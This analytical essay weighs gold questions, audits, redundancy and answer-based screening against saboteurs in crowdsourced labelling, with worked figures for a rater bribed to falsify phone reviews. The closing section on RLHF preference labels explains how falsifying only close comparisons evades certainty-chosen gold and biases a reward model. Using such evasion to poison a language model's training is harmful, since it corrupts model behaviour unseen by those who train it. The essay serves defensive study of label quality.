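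The percentage increase in cost depends on how many answers the requester buys, because expert time is a smaller part of a larger bill. Suppose an expert's answer costs four times as much as a worker's. Going from 100 to 469 gold questions costs as much as 1,476 worker answers, which adds about 20% to the cost of the 7,425 answers the requester already pays for in the reviews job. With one-page workers, the requester needs 2,344 more questions, and the increase is about 70%. Both percentages are probably too low, because the expert also has to write explanations and deal with complaints.

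In the simulations by Checco and colleagues, collecting more answers per ordinary item had only a limited effect, partly because $r$ cancels.

Another simple method is to show whichever gold question has been shown least often so far. Checco and colleagues reran one of their simulations this way. The colluding workers' accuracy changed by less than 2.5% and their time per page by a matter of seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. They suggest that with a small pool, picking the least-seen question is nearly the same as picking at random. The method can't change how often gold questions are shown on average, only how much that number varies between questions. With a pool of 469, that variation is the main remaining problem, so the method might help more, though they didn't test it on a pool that large relative to the amount of work.

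They also raise the possibility of showing a few gold questions very often, to confuse a program that sorts items into a frequent group and a rare one. They leave this for future work, and the tactic would presumably sacrifice those few questions.

Checco and colleagues are more hopeful about keeping workers longer through better task design or rewards. Fewer people then pass through the entry page, each sees different gold questions afterward, and experienced workers tend to do better work. But Appen reminds requesters that the size of the gold pool limits how long a worker can stay. Its newer product lets requesters turn that limit off, and workers who reach it then continue without gold on their remaining pages.

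Longer stays also reduce the number of people a saboteur must recruit. A worker who stays for thirty pages sees more than five of the forty phone complaints, so outvoting the honest workers on all forty would take about 15 recruits instead of fifty. The workforce would also be much smaller, so the saboteur would still need about the same fraction of it, but 15 people are easier to find and to keep quiet than fifty.

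Generated gold, which a program makes by planting a known error in a verified item, could give every worker questions that nobody has seen before. Checco and colleagues call this an ideal solution if the questions are really different. The program they designed for colluding workers compares items by a fingerprint that hardly changes when only a few words do. It would treat ten versions of one business listing, each with a different wrong phone number, as the same question, and a person with a good memory might too. The requester should therefore count exposure by the original listing, and would still need many listings. Checco and colleagues also suggest showing all text as images so that a program can't compare it, but this would require major changes to the platform and wouldn't stop people from recognising what they read.

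### What fresh gold can't change

If no gold question ever reaches a second worker, workers can't use repetition to spot gold questions, and the threat of removal regains much of its effect. But the phone rater still answers only 19 gold questions. If the requester draws them at random from the reviews, the chance that they include a phone complaint is 32%, the same as with a pool of 100. A pool of 469 would contain about nine phone complaints instead of two, but the rater would not answer any more gold questions. If the expert writes gold questions only about other products, the chance is zero, however often the requester replaces the pool.

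## Whether gold can be aimed at the items an attacker would choose

A requester who fears that someone will falsify labels on phone complaints can put phone complaints in the gold pool. This is the best reply defenders of gold have to the objection that randomly chosen gold is unlikely to include the items an attacker targets.

Take a careful attacker who falsifies one in ten items on a topic that makes up 1% of the work, which is one item in a thousand overall. If the requester draws twenty hidden gold questions at random from the job, the chance that the attacker falsifies at least one of them is

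$$1-0.999^{20}\approx2.0\%.$$

Now suppose the requester places ten of the twenty inside the topic and draws the other ten at random. The attacker falsifies each of those ten with a chance of one in ten, so the figure becomes

$$1-0.9^{10}\times0.999^{10}\approx65\%.$$

The chance is 33 times as high with the same number of gold questions. If the requester picks the wrong topic, only the ten random questions can help.

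| Share of the topic's items that the attacker falsifies | 20 random | 10 random, 10 in the right topic | 10 random, 10 in the wrong topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 100% | 9.6% |
| One in ten | 2.0% | 65% | 1.0% |
| One in a hundred | 0.2% | 9.7% | 0.1% |

A wrong guess therefore halves an already poor chance. Against the one-in-ten attacker, aiming gold beats drawing it at random if the guess has more than about a 1.5% chance of being right. A blind pick from a hundred equal-sized topics has only a 1% chance, but a requester with any idea of who might gain from false labels should do much better.

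Spreading aimed questions over more guessed topics quickly reduces the advantage of aiming them. Ten questions divided between two topics give a 41% chance of catching a false answer on a given topic. The chance falls to 19% with five topics and 10% with ten.

The requester also has to guess personally which items an attacker would choose. On marketplace platforms the requester usually controls the design of the task, and Daniel and colleagues note that the platform may not know enough about a task to judge its risks. Appen, for example, can't be expected to know which phone company has something to hide. The requester may know that, and certainly knows which labels will lead to a decision.

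### Scoring the topic separately

Adding phone complaints to the gold pool isn't enough if the requester keeps the ordinary pass threshold. Under the Figure Eight settings, the rater who wants the phone to look good will answer the ten entry questions honestly. Suppose five of the nine hidden questions are phone complaints and the rater falsifies all five. The rater still passes, with a final score of 14 out of 19, or 74%. The running score drops below 70% only if all five complaints are among the first six hidden questions, which happens in about 5% of possible orders.

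If the requester scores the five phone complaints separately and removes anyone who gets three or more wrong, the rule is certain to remove the rater. An honest worker who is right 90% of the time has a 0.9% chance of being removed, so the requester should expect to lose fewer than one of the 74 honest workers.

The careful attacker is harder to identify. If this attacker makes honest mistakes on 10% of items and also falsifies one in ten answers on the topic, the error rate there is 19%, compared with 10% for an honest worker. To catch 80% of such attackers while flagging 5% of honest workers, as before, the requester needs about 84 gold questions inside the topic, by the same normal approximation. With random gold, the requester would need about 690,000, because the attacker's overall error rate is only 10.09%. A permanent employee might well answer 84 aimed questions over several months,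 but a crowd worker who leaves after nine pages won't.

A requester can use less gold overall by reserving most of it for workers whose first answers look doubtful. On a longer job, every worker might get two aimed questions, and anyone who misses either might get eight more. An honest worker who is right 90% of the time then answers 3.5 aimed questions on average instead of ten. The phone rater always gets all ten. But the careful attacker answers the first two correctly about two times in three and then gets no more, so this scheme catches that attacker less often than giving everyone ten would.

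A low score on one topic can also have an innocent cause. Zheng, Li and Cheng point out in *DOCS* that most models of workers assume the same quality on every task, although real workers do better in some subjects than in others. Someone who is right about cameras and wrong about phones may just not understand complaints about phones. Gold aimed at phones can't distinguish this from deliberate mislabeling. But the low score is enough reason for the requester to discard that worker's phone labels and keep the rest, which is fairer than a ban and protects the data equally well.

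### What the mix of answers teaches honest workers

Workers learn from gold questions, so changing those questions may change how honest workers label the real items. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* by varying how often each label was the correct answer to a gold question while keeping the job the same.

Le and colleagues had workers judge whether products found by an online shop's search engine matched what the customer had typed. A phone case, for example, was "not matching" for the search "iphone", because the customer wanted the phone. Of the search results used to score the workers, 82.67% were "not matching", 14.5% were "matching", and the rest were off topic or spam. Le and colleagues ran five versions of the job, varying the share of gold questions whose right answer was "not matching" from 8% to 84%.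 Workers had to get through 20 gold questions to enter, then answered five more for every 20 search results, with an explanation after each mistake.

Individual workers did best when the gold resembled the job. Their average accuracy rose steadily from 69.0% in the group with the fewest "not matching" gold answers to 79.0% in the group with the most. Even the best group scored below the 82.67% that a person would have got by answering "not matching" every time.

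The majority vote over five workers per result, however, was most accurate, at 87.67%, in the group whose gold was split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching". With gold that resembled the job, it was 85% accurate. Le and colleagues think that workers notice when one answer dominates and then miss the exceptions. Mistakes from a shared expectation would also tend to survive a vote, since several workers make them on the same item.

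This is fairly weak evidence for balanced gold. Each mix had one group, in which 17 to 37 workers passed the entry questions. If the scored set had 600 results, which fits the published percentages, the gap between 85% and 87.67% is 16 results and could be chance. The study also provides no direct evidence about saboteurs, because Le and colleagues were interested in training and in workers who rush.

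The case for over-representing rare answers in the gold is stronger on arithmetic grounds. If 82.67% of the gold has the same answer, a worker who always gives that answer has about a 90% chance of getting at least 14 of 19 gold questions right. With the most even mix in the experiment, where "not matching" was the right answer 47.3% of the time, a worker who always answers "not matching" has about a 2% chance. Gold also cannot test a rare answer that it never includes. The even mix contained no spam, so a worker's gold score did not show whether that worker would report spam.

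The same difficulty arises when five of 2,000 reviews describe a battery fire. To test whether a worker will report a fire, the requester needs far more gold questions about fires than a representative sample of the reviews would contain. Workers who keep seeing reviews about fires may then start to mistake mentions of a warm battery for fires.

Balancing the gold questions about the phone leaves fewer that can catch an attacker. If all the phone gold consists of complaints, honest workers may learn to mark anything about the phone as unfavourable. The requester can prevent this by including favourable phone reviews, but a rater who wants the phone to look good will answer those truthfully. If five of the ten aimed questions are complaints, an attacker who falsifies one complaint in ten has a 41% chance of falsifying at least one gold question, down from 65% when all ten are complaints.

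### How aimed gold gives itself away

A worker who completes nine pages after the entry page sees 1.6 ordinary phone complaints on average. If five of the nine hidden gold questions are also phone complaints, about three in four of the phone complaints the worker sees are gold. Under a one-strike rule on phone complaints, a worker with \$50 to lose would then be deterred from taking bribes of up to about \$154 per false label, up from \$2.63.

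But phone complaints then make up more than 7% of what the worker sees on those pages, instead of 2%, and anyone with a special interest in the phone could notice. Whether that does harm depends on what else that person would be willing to falsify. A rater who cares only about this phone, and who realises that most complaints about it are tests, can either label them honestly or risk removal. The requester is content with honest labels, so it does no harm if this rater learns which items the requester expected an attacker to choose. A rater paid to promote all of the company's products can instead falsify labels for its headphones, where the requester has no gold.

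If attackers can choose among ten equally attractive topics and can see which ones have gold questions, the requester has to cover all ten evenly, and ten aimed questions give only the 10% chance calculated above. Aiming therefore works best against attackers whose goal is narrow and hard to change, or who can't tell what the requester suspects.

Repetition is a worse leak because it reveals which particular questions are gold. If 75 workers each answer five phone gold questions, they produce 375 answers. To show each question only three times, like an ordinary review, the requester would need 125 different phone complaints with known answers, but the job contains only forty. With ten phone complaints in the pool, each would go to 37 or 38 workers, and a group that compared notes would soon recognise them.

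The requester could bring in complaints from other shops, or generate some by changing the product name in a clear complaint about a different phone. Either source may leave traces in the wording or the details. With only forty complaints, though, the expert might as well label them all and not ask the crowd about them. Aiming gold at a sensitive topic makes more sense when the topic is large. If the topic makes up 1% of a million reviews, it has 10,000 items, which is too many for one expert to label cheaply and enough to supply plenty of gold.

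### Sensitive items with no agreed answer

Knowing the attacker's topic doesn't help the requester if the attacker falsifies only the doubtful items on that topic, where a false label is easiest to excuse and most likely to change the result of the vote. If the gold questions are ten clear phone complaints, the rater can label them all correctly and still mark every mixed review as favourable, so the chance of falsifying a gold question is back to zero. The requester would need gold questions among the mixed reviews.

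*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) observes that most crowdsourcing projects assess quality by assuming each item has one right answer, although many annotation tasks allow several interpretations. This assumption does little harm when an item is easy. On a politically sensitive or commercially valuable topic, many items may be debatable, and the expert who writes the answer key may also have a stake in the answer.

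A requester can sometimes get around this by scoring how far a worker's answers lean one way over several doubtful items. Suppose a trusted panel has labelled ten mixed phone reviews, and each honest worker has a 60% chance of marking each one unfavourable. An honest worker whose answers are independent across items would mark all ten favourable about once in 9,500 attempts, while the phone rater would do so every time.

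This takes more work than ordinary gold. The panel has to be large enough to establish the usual split. Some honest people are also lenient about everything, so the requester would want the same worker's answers on mixed reviews of other products to separate leniency from an interest in the phone. Even then, a sincere admirer of the phone would look identical to a paid one. Ten doubtful gold questions on one small topic would also be conspicuous, for the reasons already given.

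### One person with many accounts

A requester who judges each worker separately needs enough gold answers from each one. When one person runs several accounts, the requester can pool their answers if it can tell which accounts belong together. Security researchers call such accounts *sybils*. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that groups accounts by their answers and then uses gold to judge each group.

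The method begins by comparing every pair of workers on the items they have both answered. Each match counts as $+1$ and each mismatch as $-1$. The average of these is then multiplied by a reliability weight,

$$R=\frac{2}{1+1.3^{-n}}-1,$$

where $n$ is the number of items they share. One shared item gives a weight of 0.13 and three give 0.37, so a single coincidence can't make two strangers look like partners. A program then merges the most similar workers into groups, and goes on merging until the remaining groups are about as unlike each other as an honest worker and a sybil account would be.

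The requester then assigns ten gold questions at random among the workers and checks the majority answer of each group. If a group gets fewer than 70% of its gold questions right, the requester treats its members as sybils, except those who have answered fewer than five questions in all. Later, the requester compares new accounts with the existing groups and can stop a new account before it has done much work.

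Ten gold questions can expose most sybils here because they test a few groups instead of every worker. In one simulation, 60% of 100 workers were sybils and honest workers were right only 70% of the time. The method found every sybil, and 91% of the accounts it flagged were sybils. It did worse on questions with only two possible answers. There it found 83% of the sybils, and 84% of the flagged accounts were sybils, but removing them still raised the accuracy of the final labels from 51% to 85%.

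Yuan and colleagues also ran the method on ChinaCrowds, a live crowdsourcing platform, and found one job under attack. Seven of its twelve workers were sybils, accounts run by one person. Ten workers had taken part when the program first grouped them. It flagged all six sybils among them and, judging from the reported precision of 85.7%, one honest worker. It then classified two newcomers correctly after six questions each. Real attacks are rare in this literature, but this one was small. The six sybils also shared a bank account, so payment records would have exposed them without any gold questions.

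The method's calculations assume that sybil accounts copy one another's answers and are only as accurate as random guessing. Yuan and colleagues leave out strategic attackers, who they say would need a lot of manual labour and wouldn't show up in an analysis of answers. They also limit the method to items with one correct answer.

Several accounts run by the phone rater would defeat it at both stages. They answer like good honest workers on the 98% of items that don't concern the phone, so the program would most likely group them with everyone else. In the reviews job, two workers share only about two items on average, and those are seldom phone complaints. Even if the program isolated the accounts, they would get about 98% of random gold right and easily pass the 70% mark.

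Pooled gold becomes useful if the requester links the accounts in some other way. Yuan and colleagues suggest using user profiles to find attackers whose answers can't reveal them, and shared payment details would also work. Ten linked accounts answer 190 gold questions together. If all of these were hidden and drawn at random from the reviews, there would be a 98% chance of including at least one phone complaint, compared with 32% for one account. Aiming the gold at the topic helps further, because the 84 topic questions needed to identify the careful attacker can be split across the accounts, with eight or nine for each.

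## Whether checking the real work does better than planting questions

Instead of planting questions, a requester can check workers' answers to ordinary items, either by having an expert audit a sample or by having several workers label each item.

### Auditing after submission

Nobody decides whether an expert will check a complaint until after the phone rater has labeled it. The rater has no repeated question or outdated wording to notice, and workers can't identify the checked items by comparing the questions they saw. An audit can also include the mixed reviews that requesters leave out of gold pools, because the expert doesn't need a fixed answer key and can judge either label reasonable.

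However, checking real answers is no more likely to catch a falsified one than asking the same number of random gold questions. Each worker in the reviews job answers 81 ordinary items. To check an average of 19 per worker, the expert has to relabel 469 of the 2,000 reviews. The chance that the phone rater's checked items include a complaint he or she falsified is about 32%, the same as with 19 random gold questions. Catching a rarer target still takes hundreds of checked answers per worker (299 if the target makes up 1% of items).

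The requester would also need 469 gold questions to keep gold no more exposed than the reviews. If an expert's answer costs as much as four worker answers, the reviews and the gold questions each cost as much as 1,876 worker answers. With gold, the requester also pays for 1,425 worker answers that add nothing to the dataset, so an audit gives the same coverage as a well-hidden gold pool for a little over half the price. A pool of 100 gold questions is cheaper but easier to recognise.

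An audit is also easier to target at a particular topic. After the workers submit their labels, the expert can relabel all forty phone reviews without any worker noticing. The requester still has to choose the topic, but can do so after seeing the labels, for instance if a phone with a poor reputation has done surprisingly well.

The main disadvantage of an audit is that it finds wrong labels only after the work is done, when the worker may have left. As with gold questions, a single wrong label doesn't show whether the worker lied or made a mistake, but in an audit the expert can correct it.

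*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) treats random spot checks and gold questions as equivalent, and calls both expensive and even impossible where opinions are very subjective, such as opinions about a restaurant visit. The two methods are equivalent only if workers can't recognise the gold questions.

### Paying workers by audit

Random audits can deter cheating on every item, even when workers can recognise the gold questions. If the requester audits 5% of items and a worker has \$50 to lose, the worker has no financial reason to accept a bribe below \$2.63 on any item, including phone complaints. The requester has to hold back the pay, or the offer of more work, until the audit is finished. A one-strike rule is as unfair to honest workers with audits as it is with gold questions.

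*Peer prediction* schemes reward workers for how their answers compare with one another's. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, asked whether combining such a scheme with audits would let the requester audit less. In their example, students grade essays. A student can read the essay, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar, which takes almost none. If everyone grades by length, they all agree and collect the reward. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme cannot guarantee that honest grading always pays everyone at least as well as such a shortcut if it relies only on the students' reports and requires no advance knowledge of how their judgements are distributed.

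They then compare two schemes. In the plain scheme, the requester audits each item with probability $p$, rewards agreement with the expert on audited items, and pays a fixed amount on the rest. The hybrid replaces that fixed amount with a peer-prediction reward. Let $p_{ds}$ be the lowest audit rate at which honest effort is a worker's best choice in the plain scheme, whatever the others do. Let $p_{Pareto}$ be the lowest rate at which the hybrid pays everyone at least as well for honesty as for the shortcut. The theorem, as *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) restates it, is

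$$p_{Pareto}\ge p_{ds}$$

whatever the effort costs, provided that the hybrid would favour the shortcut if effort were free and nobody audited. Gao and colleagues find that every peer-prediction scheme they know of to which the result applies meets this condition. The hybrid needs at least as many audits because some of them only offset the reward for taking the shortcut.

The result applies to workers who want the requester's money, not to a committed saboteur. The requester can still compare workers' answers for other purposes, such as choosing the final label.

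### A few expert ratings in a hostile crowd

A small audit can be much more useful if it helps the requester decide which workers to believe. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that this can work even when most workers are colluding adversaries.

In their simplest setting, $n$ workers rate the quality of $n$ items from 0 to 1. At least a share $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable, which means that their ratings match the requester's on average and their errors are independent. The others may do anything, and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. The requester wants to find the best share $\beta$ of the items. Each worker rates up to $k$ random items and the requester personally rates $k_0$. Suppose

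$$k\ge\frac{C_1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k_0\ge\frac{C_2\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2},$$

where the theorem doesn't give the values of the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the requester can choose $\beta n$ items whose average quality is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the true best $\beta n$. Neither requirement grows with $n$, so the requester rates no more items in a crowd of a million than in a crowd of a thousand.

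The method relies on reliable workers agreeing about which items are best, so that they form one large group. If $\alpha$ is 20%, the crowd can contain at most five separate groups of that size. Some may consist of adversaries, but the requester can rate a few random items and see which group agrees with those ratings. The groups are hard to find because two workers will almost never have rated the same item. A program therefore estimates the missing ratings by looking for a few patterns that many workers share.

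The requester's own ratings are essential when reliable workers are in the minority. Adversaries could rate in exactly the same pattern as the reliable workers but with the items shuffled, and the workers' ratings alone wouldn't show which group was genuine. The requester rates last, so the adversaries can't adapt to the requester's ratings.

The theorem requires many ratings for a small job. Suppose the requester wants the 1,000 most favourable of the 2,000 reviews, 90% of workers are reliable, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. With both constants set to 1 to give a sense of scale, the requester would rate about 620 reviews and each worker about 27,000, far more than the 2,000 in the job. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number required from each worker can probably be reduced. For now, the theorem mainly shows that a requester doesn't need an honest majority.

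The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the chosen items, not the quality of any single one. If 40 complaints replace 40 fully favourable reviews among the chosen 1,000, average quality falls by at most 0.04, well within the allowed 0.1. The phone rater could therefore get everything they wanted without violating the guarantee. To rule out even one worthless item, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.001, which would raise the workers' requirement by a factor of 100 million.

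### Giving each item to several workers

Redundancy is the only one of these checks that can reach every item. Suppose honest workers are right 90% of the time, err independently, and label a review as favourable or unfavourable. The majority is then correct this often:

| Answers per item | No attackers | One attacker | Two colluding attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 0% | not applicable |
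| Three | 97% | 81% | 0% |
| Five | 99% | 95% | 73% |

The 81% is the chance that both honest workers are right and outvote the attacker.

Random assignment helps a lot. On average, the phone rater labels fewer than two of the forty complaints, so with three answers per review, the rater changes only about a quarter of one final label. Two colluding attackers among 75 workers have only about a 4% chance of both receiving any of the same complaints. This protection disappears if workers can choose their own items, because the attackers can then choose the same complaints.

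Comparing several people's answers offers no protection on items that only one person labels, and some requesters collect several answers only for a sample. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI generally shared 5% of tasks between ten labelers as one of several occasional checks on their quality. This overlap can show which labelers often disagree with the rest, but it doesn't protect the other 95% of tasks.

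Voting also depends on workers making different mistakes. If two of the three copy the same language model and it is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, because the copied errors outvote the honest worker. Three independent workers with the same accuracy would reach 97%. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this copying. A model labels some of the items too, and the items it gave the same answer are grouped together. Within each group, a worker's score rises when they agree with a colleague on the same item and falls when their answer on one item matches the colleague's answer on a different item, so someone who only copies the model scores about zero.

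Zhang and colleagues have a method that works against workers who copy or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly, but they warn that detecting people who work out the right answer and then decide whether to report it "may require substantial ground truth verifications". The phone rater is one of these people, so the requester is back to relying on audits.

### Auditing the disagreements

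An expert can make better use of a limited budget by checking the items on which workers disagree. If honest workers are right 90% of the time, three of them will disagree on 27% of the reviews, or about 540. A lone attacker's false label causes a disagreement 99% of the time, since both honest workers must make the same mistake to agree with it. Two attackers who give the same false label can outvote one honest worker, but the answers still differ 90% of the time.

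An expert who settles every disagreement would therefore see nearly all the false labels, compared with about 27% in a random audit of 540 reviews. This calculation assumes that honest errors are independent. Settling disagreements works less well on debatable reviews, because honest workers often disagree about them and the expert's opinion may be no better than theirs. The requester should also keep a small random audit, in case all three workers on an item are attackers.

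### Finding attackers from their answers

A requester can also use disagreements to score workers. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, do this without any known answers. They assume that most workers are honest, so an attacker's pattern of answers should look unusual.

Their first method, the *soft penalty*, ignores items on which everyone agrees. For each disputed item, it splits one penalty point among the workers who said yes and another among those who said no. If the phone rater calls a complaint favourable and two others disagree, the phone rater gets a full point and the other two get half a point each. A worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed items they labelled.

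Jagabathula and colleagues analyse adversaries who always give the same answer. Let $q$ be the share of workers who are honest and $\mu$ the average accuracy of those workers. The honest can expect lower penalties than the adversaries only if

$$q\mu>\frac12.$$

At 90% accuracy, at least 56% of workers must be honest. A second condition requires a larger majority as the adversaries' favourite answer becomes more common among the true answers, because the adversaries are then right more often. When both conditions hold and the number of answers per worker grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, the chance of missing one of these adversaries tends to zero. The method still flags some honest workers whose accuracy is low.

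The phone rater isn't that kind of adversary. If they make no mistakes on other products, their average penalty in the reviews job is about 0.56, while an honest worker who is right 90% of the time gets about 0.67. The method would therefore judge the phone rater *more* trustworthy than the honest worker. If the phone rater had the same 10% error rate as everyone else on other products, their penalty would be about 0.68, which is too close to 0.67 to tell the two apart.

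Colluding attackers can also make the soft penalty larger for honest workers than for themselves. Suppose three honest workers label each review correctly, and four attackers add a wrong answer to all 2,000. Each attacker gets a quarter of a penalty point per review, and each honest worker gets a third. The second method, the *hard penalty*, gives each whole point to one worker and spreads the points as evenly as it can across the whole job. The four attackers must then share 2,000 points, or 500 each, while 75 honest workers share the other 2,000, or about 27 each.

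The hard penalty comes with a guarantee against attackers who collude and know the honest answers. Jagabathula and colleagues use it in a voting rule that compares the worker penalised for each answer and picks the answer whose worker has the lower total penalty. For two attackers facing these 75 workers, the bound they prove allows up to 108 wrong final labels. They suspect the true limit is half that, 54, which would still allow all forty phone complaints to be mislabelled.

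No method based only on the workers' answers can remove the risk entirely. Jagabathula and colleagues show that $k$ attackers can always force the requester to guess on some items. The number of such items is at least half the size of the largest set of items that $k$ or fewer honest workers labelled between them. In the simplest case, one honest worker labels an item and one attacker gives the opposite answer, and the requester can't tell which to believe without outside information, such as an audit.

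Later methods make similar assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that honest workers err independently and do better than chance, and that adversaries haven't seen the honest answers. In a simulation with 45 honest workers in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), weighted voting did worse than a plain majority once adversaries made up about 30% of the crowd. Two statistical methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35%, though their results varied more from run to run.

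### What this screening catches in practice

Jagabathula and colleagues removed up to ten workers from each of five real datasets, which improved the accuracy of the final labels by 9.8% on average. Many of the workers were easy to spot because they had given the same answer to every item, as about 30%, 17% and 9% of workers had in three of the datasets.

*Brexit Means Brexit* collected eight answers for each Reddit post and compared each worker with the majority of the other seven. Removing the answers of careless workers, who matched that majority less than a quarter of the time, raised average agreement from 0.67 to 0.76 in one batch and from 0.60 to 0.72 in another. The paper emphasises higher final figures, 0.87 and 0.91, but these exclude every post on which fewer than five workers agreed, 34% of the first batch and 68% of the second.

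Pro-Brexit posts were only 4.5% of the finished dataset, so a partisan annotator who marked them all "neither" could still have matched the majority on about 95% of posts.

On matters of opinion, comparing workers' answers can also remove the wrong people. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. One held 123 people's judgements of harmful language, and the other held 207 crowd workers' opinions about their own work. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers answered much like everybody else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer.

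On the opinion survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone, which was right about 81% of the time because 167 of the 207 participants were honest. On the harmful-language data, two filters helped slightly if they removed only the lowest-scoring few percent. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of workers. A worker who falsifies only disputed items would be hard to distinguish from honest workers who disagree with the majority.

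### Gold, audits and redundancy compared

The costs below are for the 2,000-review job and are measured in worker answers. One expert answer costs as much as four worker answers.

| | Gold questions | Audit | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 1,825 with a pool of 100, or 3,301 with a pool of 469 | 1,876 for 469 reviews | 4,000 for a second and third answer to every review |
| Can workers recognise the check? | Often, through repetition, feedback or unusually clear answers | No, if the requester draws the sample after submission | They may know that others label the same items, but this doesn't help unless they collude |
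| Coverage of target items | 32% chance of testing a given worker on a phone complaint if gold is random, and none if the pool has no phone complaints | The same 32% if the sample is random, with disputed items included, or all forty if the expert relabels every phone review | Every item that has several answers |
| What defeats it | Recognising the gold, or falsifying only items of a kind the pool leaves out | Rare targets, and false labels that look like honest mistakes or opinions | Collusion on the same item, shared errors, and items with only one answer |

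## Gold questions for preference labels used to train language models

Most of the 2,000 reviews have a right answer that an expert can supply. Companies that train language models also pay for *preference labels*, which are judgements of which of two model responses to a prompt is better, and these often have no right answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which phone to buy, and one response recommends a certain phone while the other warns about its battery. A rater who wants that phone to look good can choose the first response and always say it was a matter of taste.

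In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the company uses these labels to train a *reward model*, a program that gives each response a score. If two responses score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model's estimate of the chance that a rater will choose the first is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The company then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. With either method, a false label can affect the model's answers to prompts that no rater saw.

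### Comparisons with no agreed answer

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives examples of pairs of responses that are hard to rank. In one pair, both responses tell the history of the bed, from simple platforms to adjustable mattresses, with many of the same facts. An expert could pick one, but a rater who picked the other wouldn't have made a mistake. The company also can't easily judge raters by how well the trained model performs, because it trains each model on a mixture of data from many sources.

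*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper by a team that built reward models, calls some preferences "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". Human raters may lack the expertise for some mathematics and coding problems, so they can disagree even where there is a right answer. When the team mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn accidental patterns such as text format. The team helped prevent this by specifying beforehand what counted as better for each pair.

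A requester can get more agreement by asking a narrower question, such as which response is safer rather than which is better. Gold questions are then easier to write, but the labels capture less of what people want from a chatbot. For one of its early datasets, Anthropic let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking, according to a passage quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). A requester who takes this approach has no obvious answer key for the contested comparisons.

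### Letting a reward model choose the gold

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes to pick gold with a reward model that already exists. The requester runs it over the unlabelled comparisons and calculates the certainty of each as

$$c=2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

Certainty is 0 when the model gives both responses an even chance of being preferred and 0.9 when it gives one of them a 95% chance. The comparisons with the highest certainty, from a few tens to a hundred, become the gold questions, and human experts can then remove the bad ones.

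The researchers tested the rule on six datasets that already had labels. In most of them, the reward model matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of the data. Two other reward models gave similar results. In one dataset, though, GPT-4 had rated the responses, so the agreement there was between two models. From another, the researchers had dropped every pair whose responses were both safe or both unsafe, which presumably removed many of the harder cases.

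Even 90% agreement is too low for an answer key. If one key in ten is wrong, an honest rater who is right 90% of the time will match only about 82% of the keys. With the Figure Eight settings, the running check would remove about 23% of such raters, compared with 3.8% if every key were right. The requester therefore needs the experts, or a much smaller share than the top tenth.

### Realistic gold and instructed checks

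The researchers also tested their gold questions on people. They hired 90 raters on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and had each one choose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For 45 raters, these were realistic gold questions, on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, called an *instructed check*. All the raters knew they would earn a bonus, worth half their base pay, only if they passed a check that looked similar to the other questions.

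The measure of success was how well the checks separated good raters from poor ones on the seven remaining pairs:

| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic gold | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic gold did better, and there is a plausible reason. A rater can pass an instructed check by reading one sentence, but has to do the actual job to pass realistic gold. (Raters who have a language model answer for them would probably pass both, since it can follow an instruction and should find the most certain comparisons easy.)

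The evidence is thin. The two gaps differ by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points even if each set of 45 raters had split evenly between passing and failing. One of the instructed checks printed in the paper tells raters to select the response that is clearly less safe. A careful rater who stuck to the original task would have failed this check, which would make the instructed checks look worse than they are.

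The seven ordinary pairs were also fairly clear-cut. The researchers needed clear answers to measure accuracy, so they kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the preferred response a chance of more than 90%. The experiment therefore shows only how well clear gold questions predict work on other clear comparisons, and its annotators had no reason to falsify particular answers.

### What the most certain comparisons leave out

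Gold questions chosen for their certainty leave out contested comparisons. Suppose a selectively reliable rater labels every clear comparison honestly, including clear ones about the phone, but chooses the phone-friendly response whenever the reward model would give each response a 40% to 60% chance of being preferred. None of those close comparisons will be gold, so the rater's gold score will be as good as an honest rater's. This is an inference from the selection rule, which its designers intended for raters who save effort. The rater wouldn't need access to the company's reward model, because people can usually tell from reading the two responses whether the choice is close.

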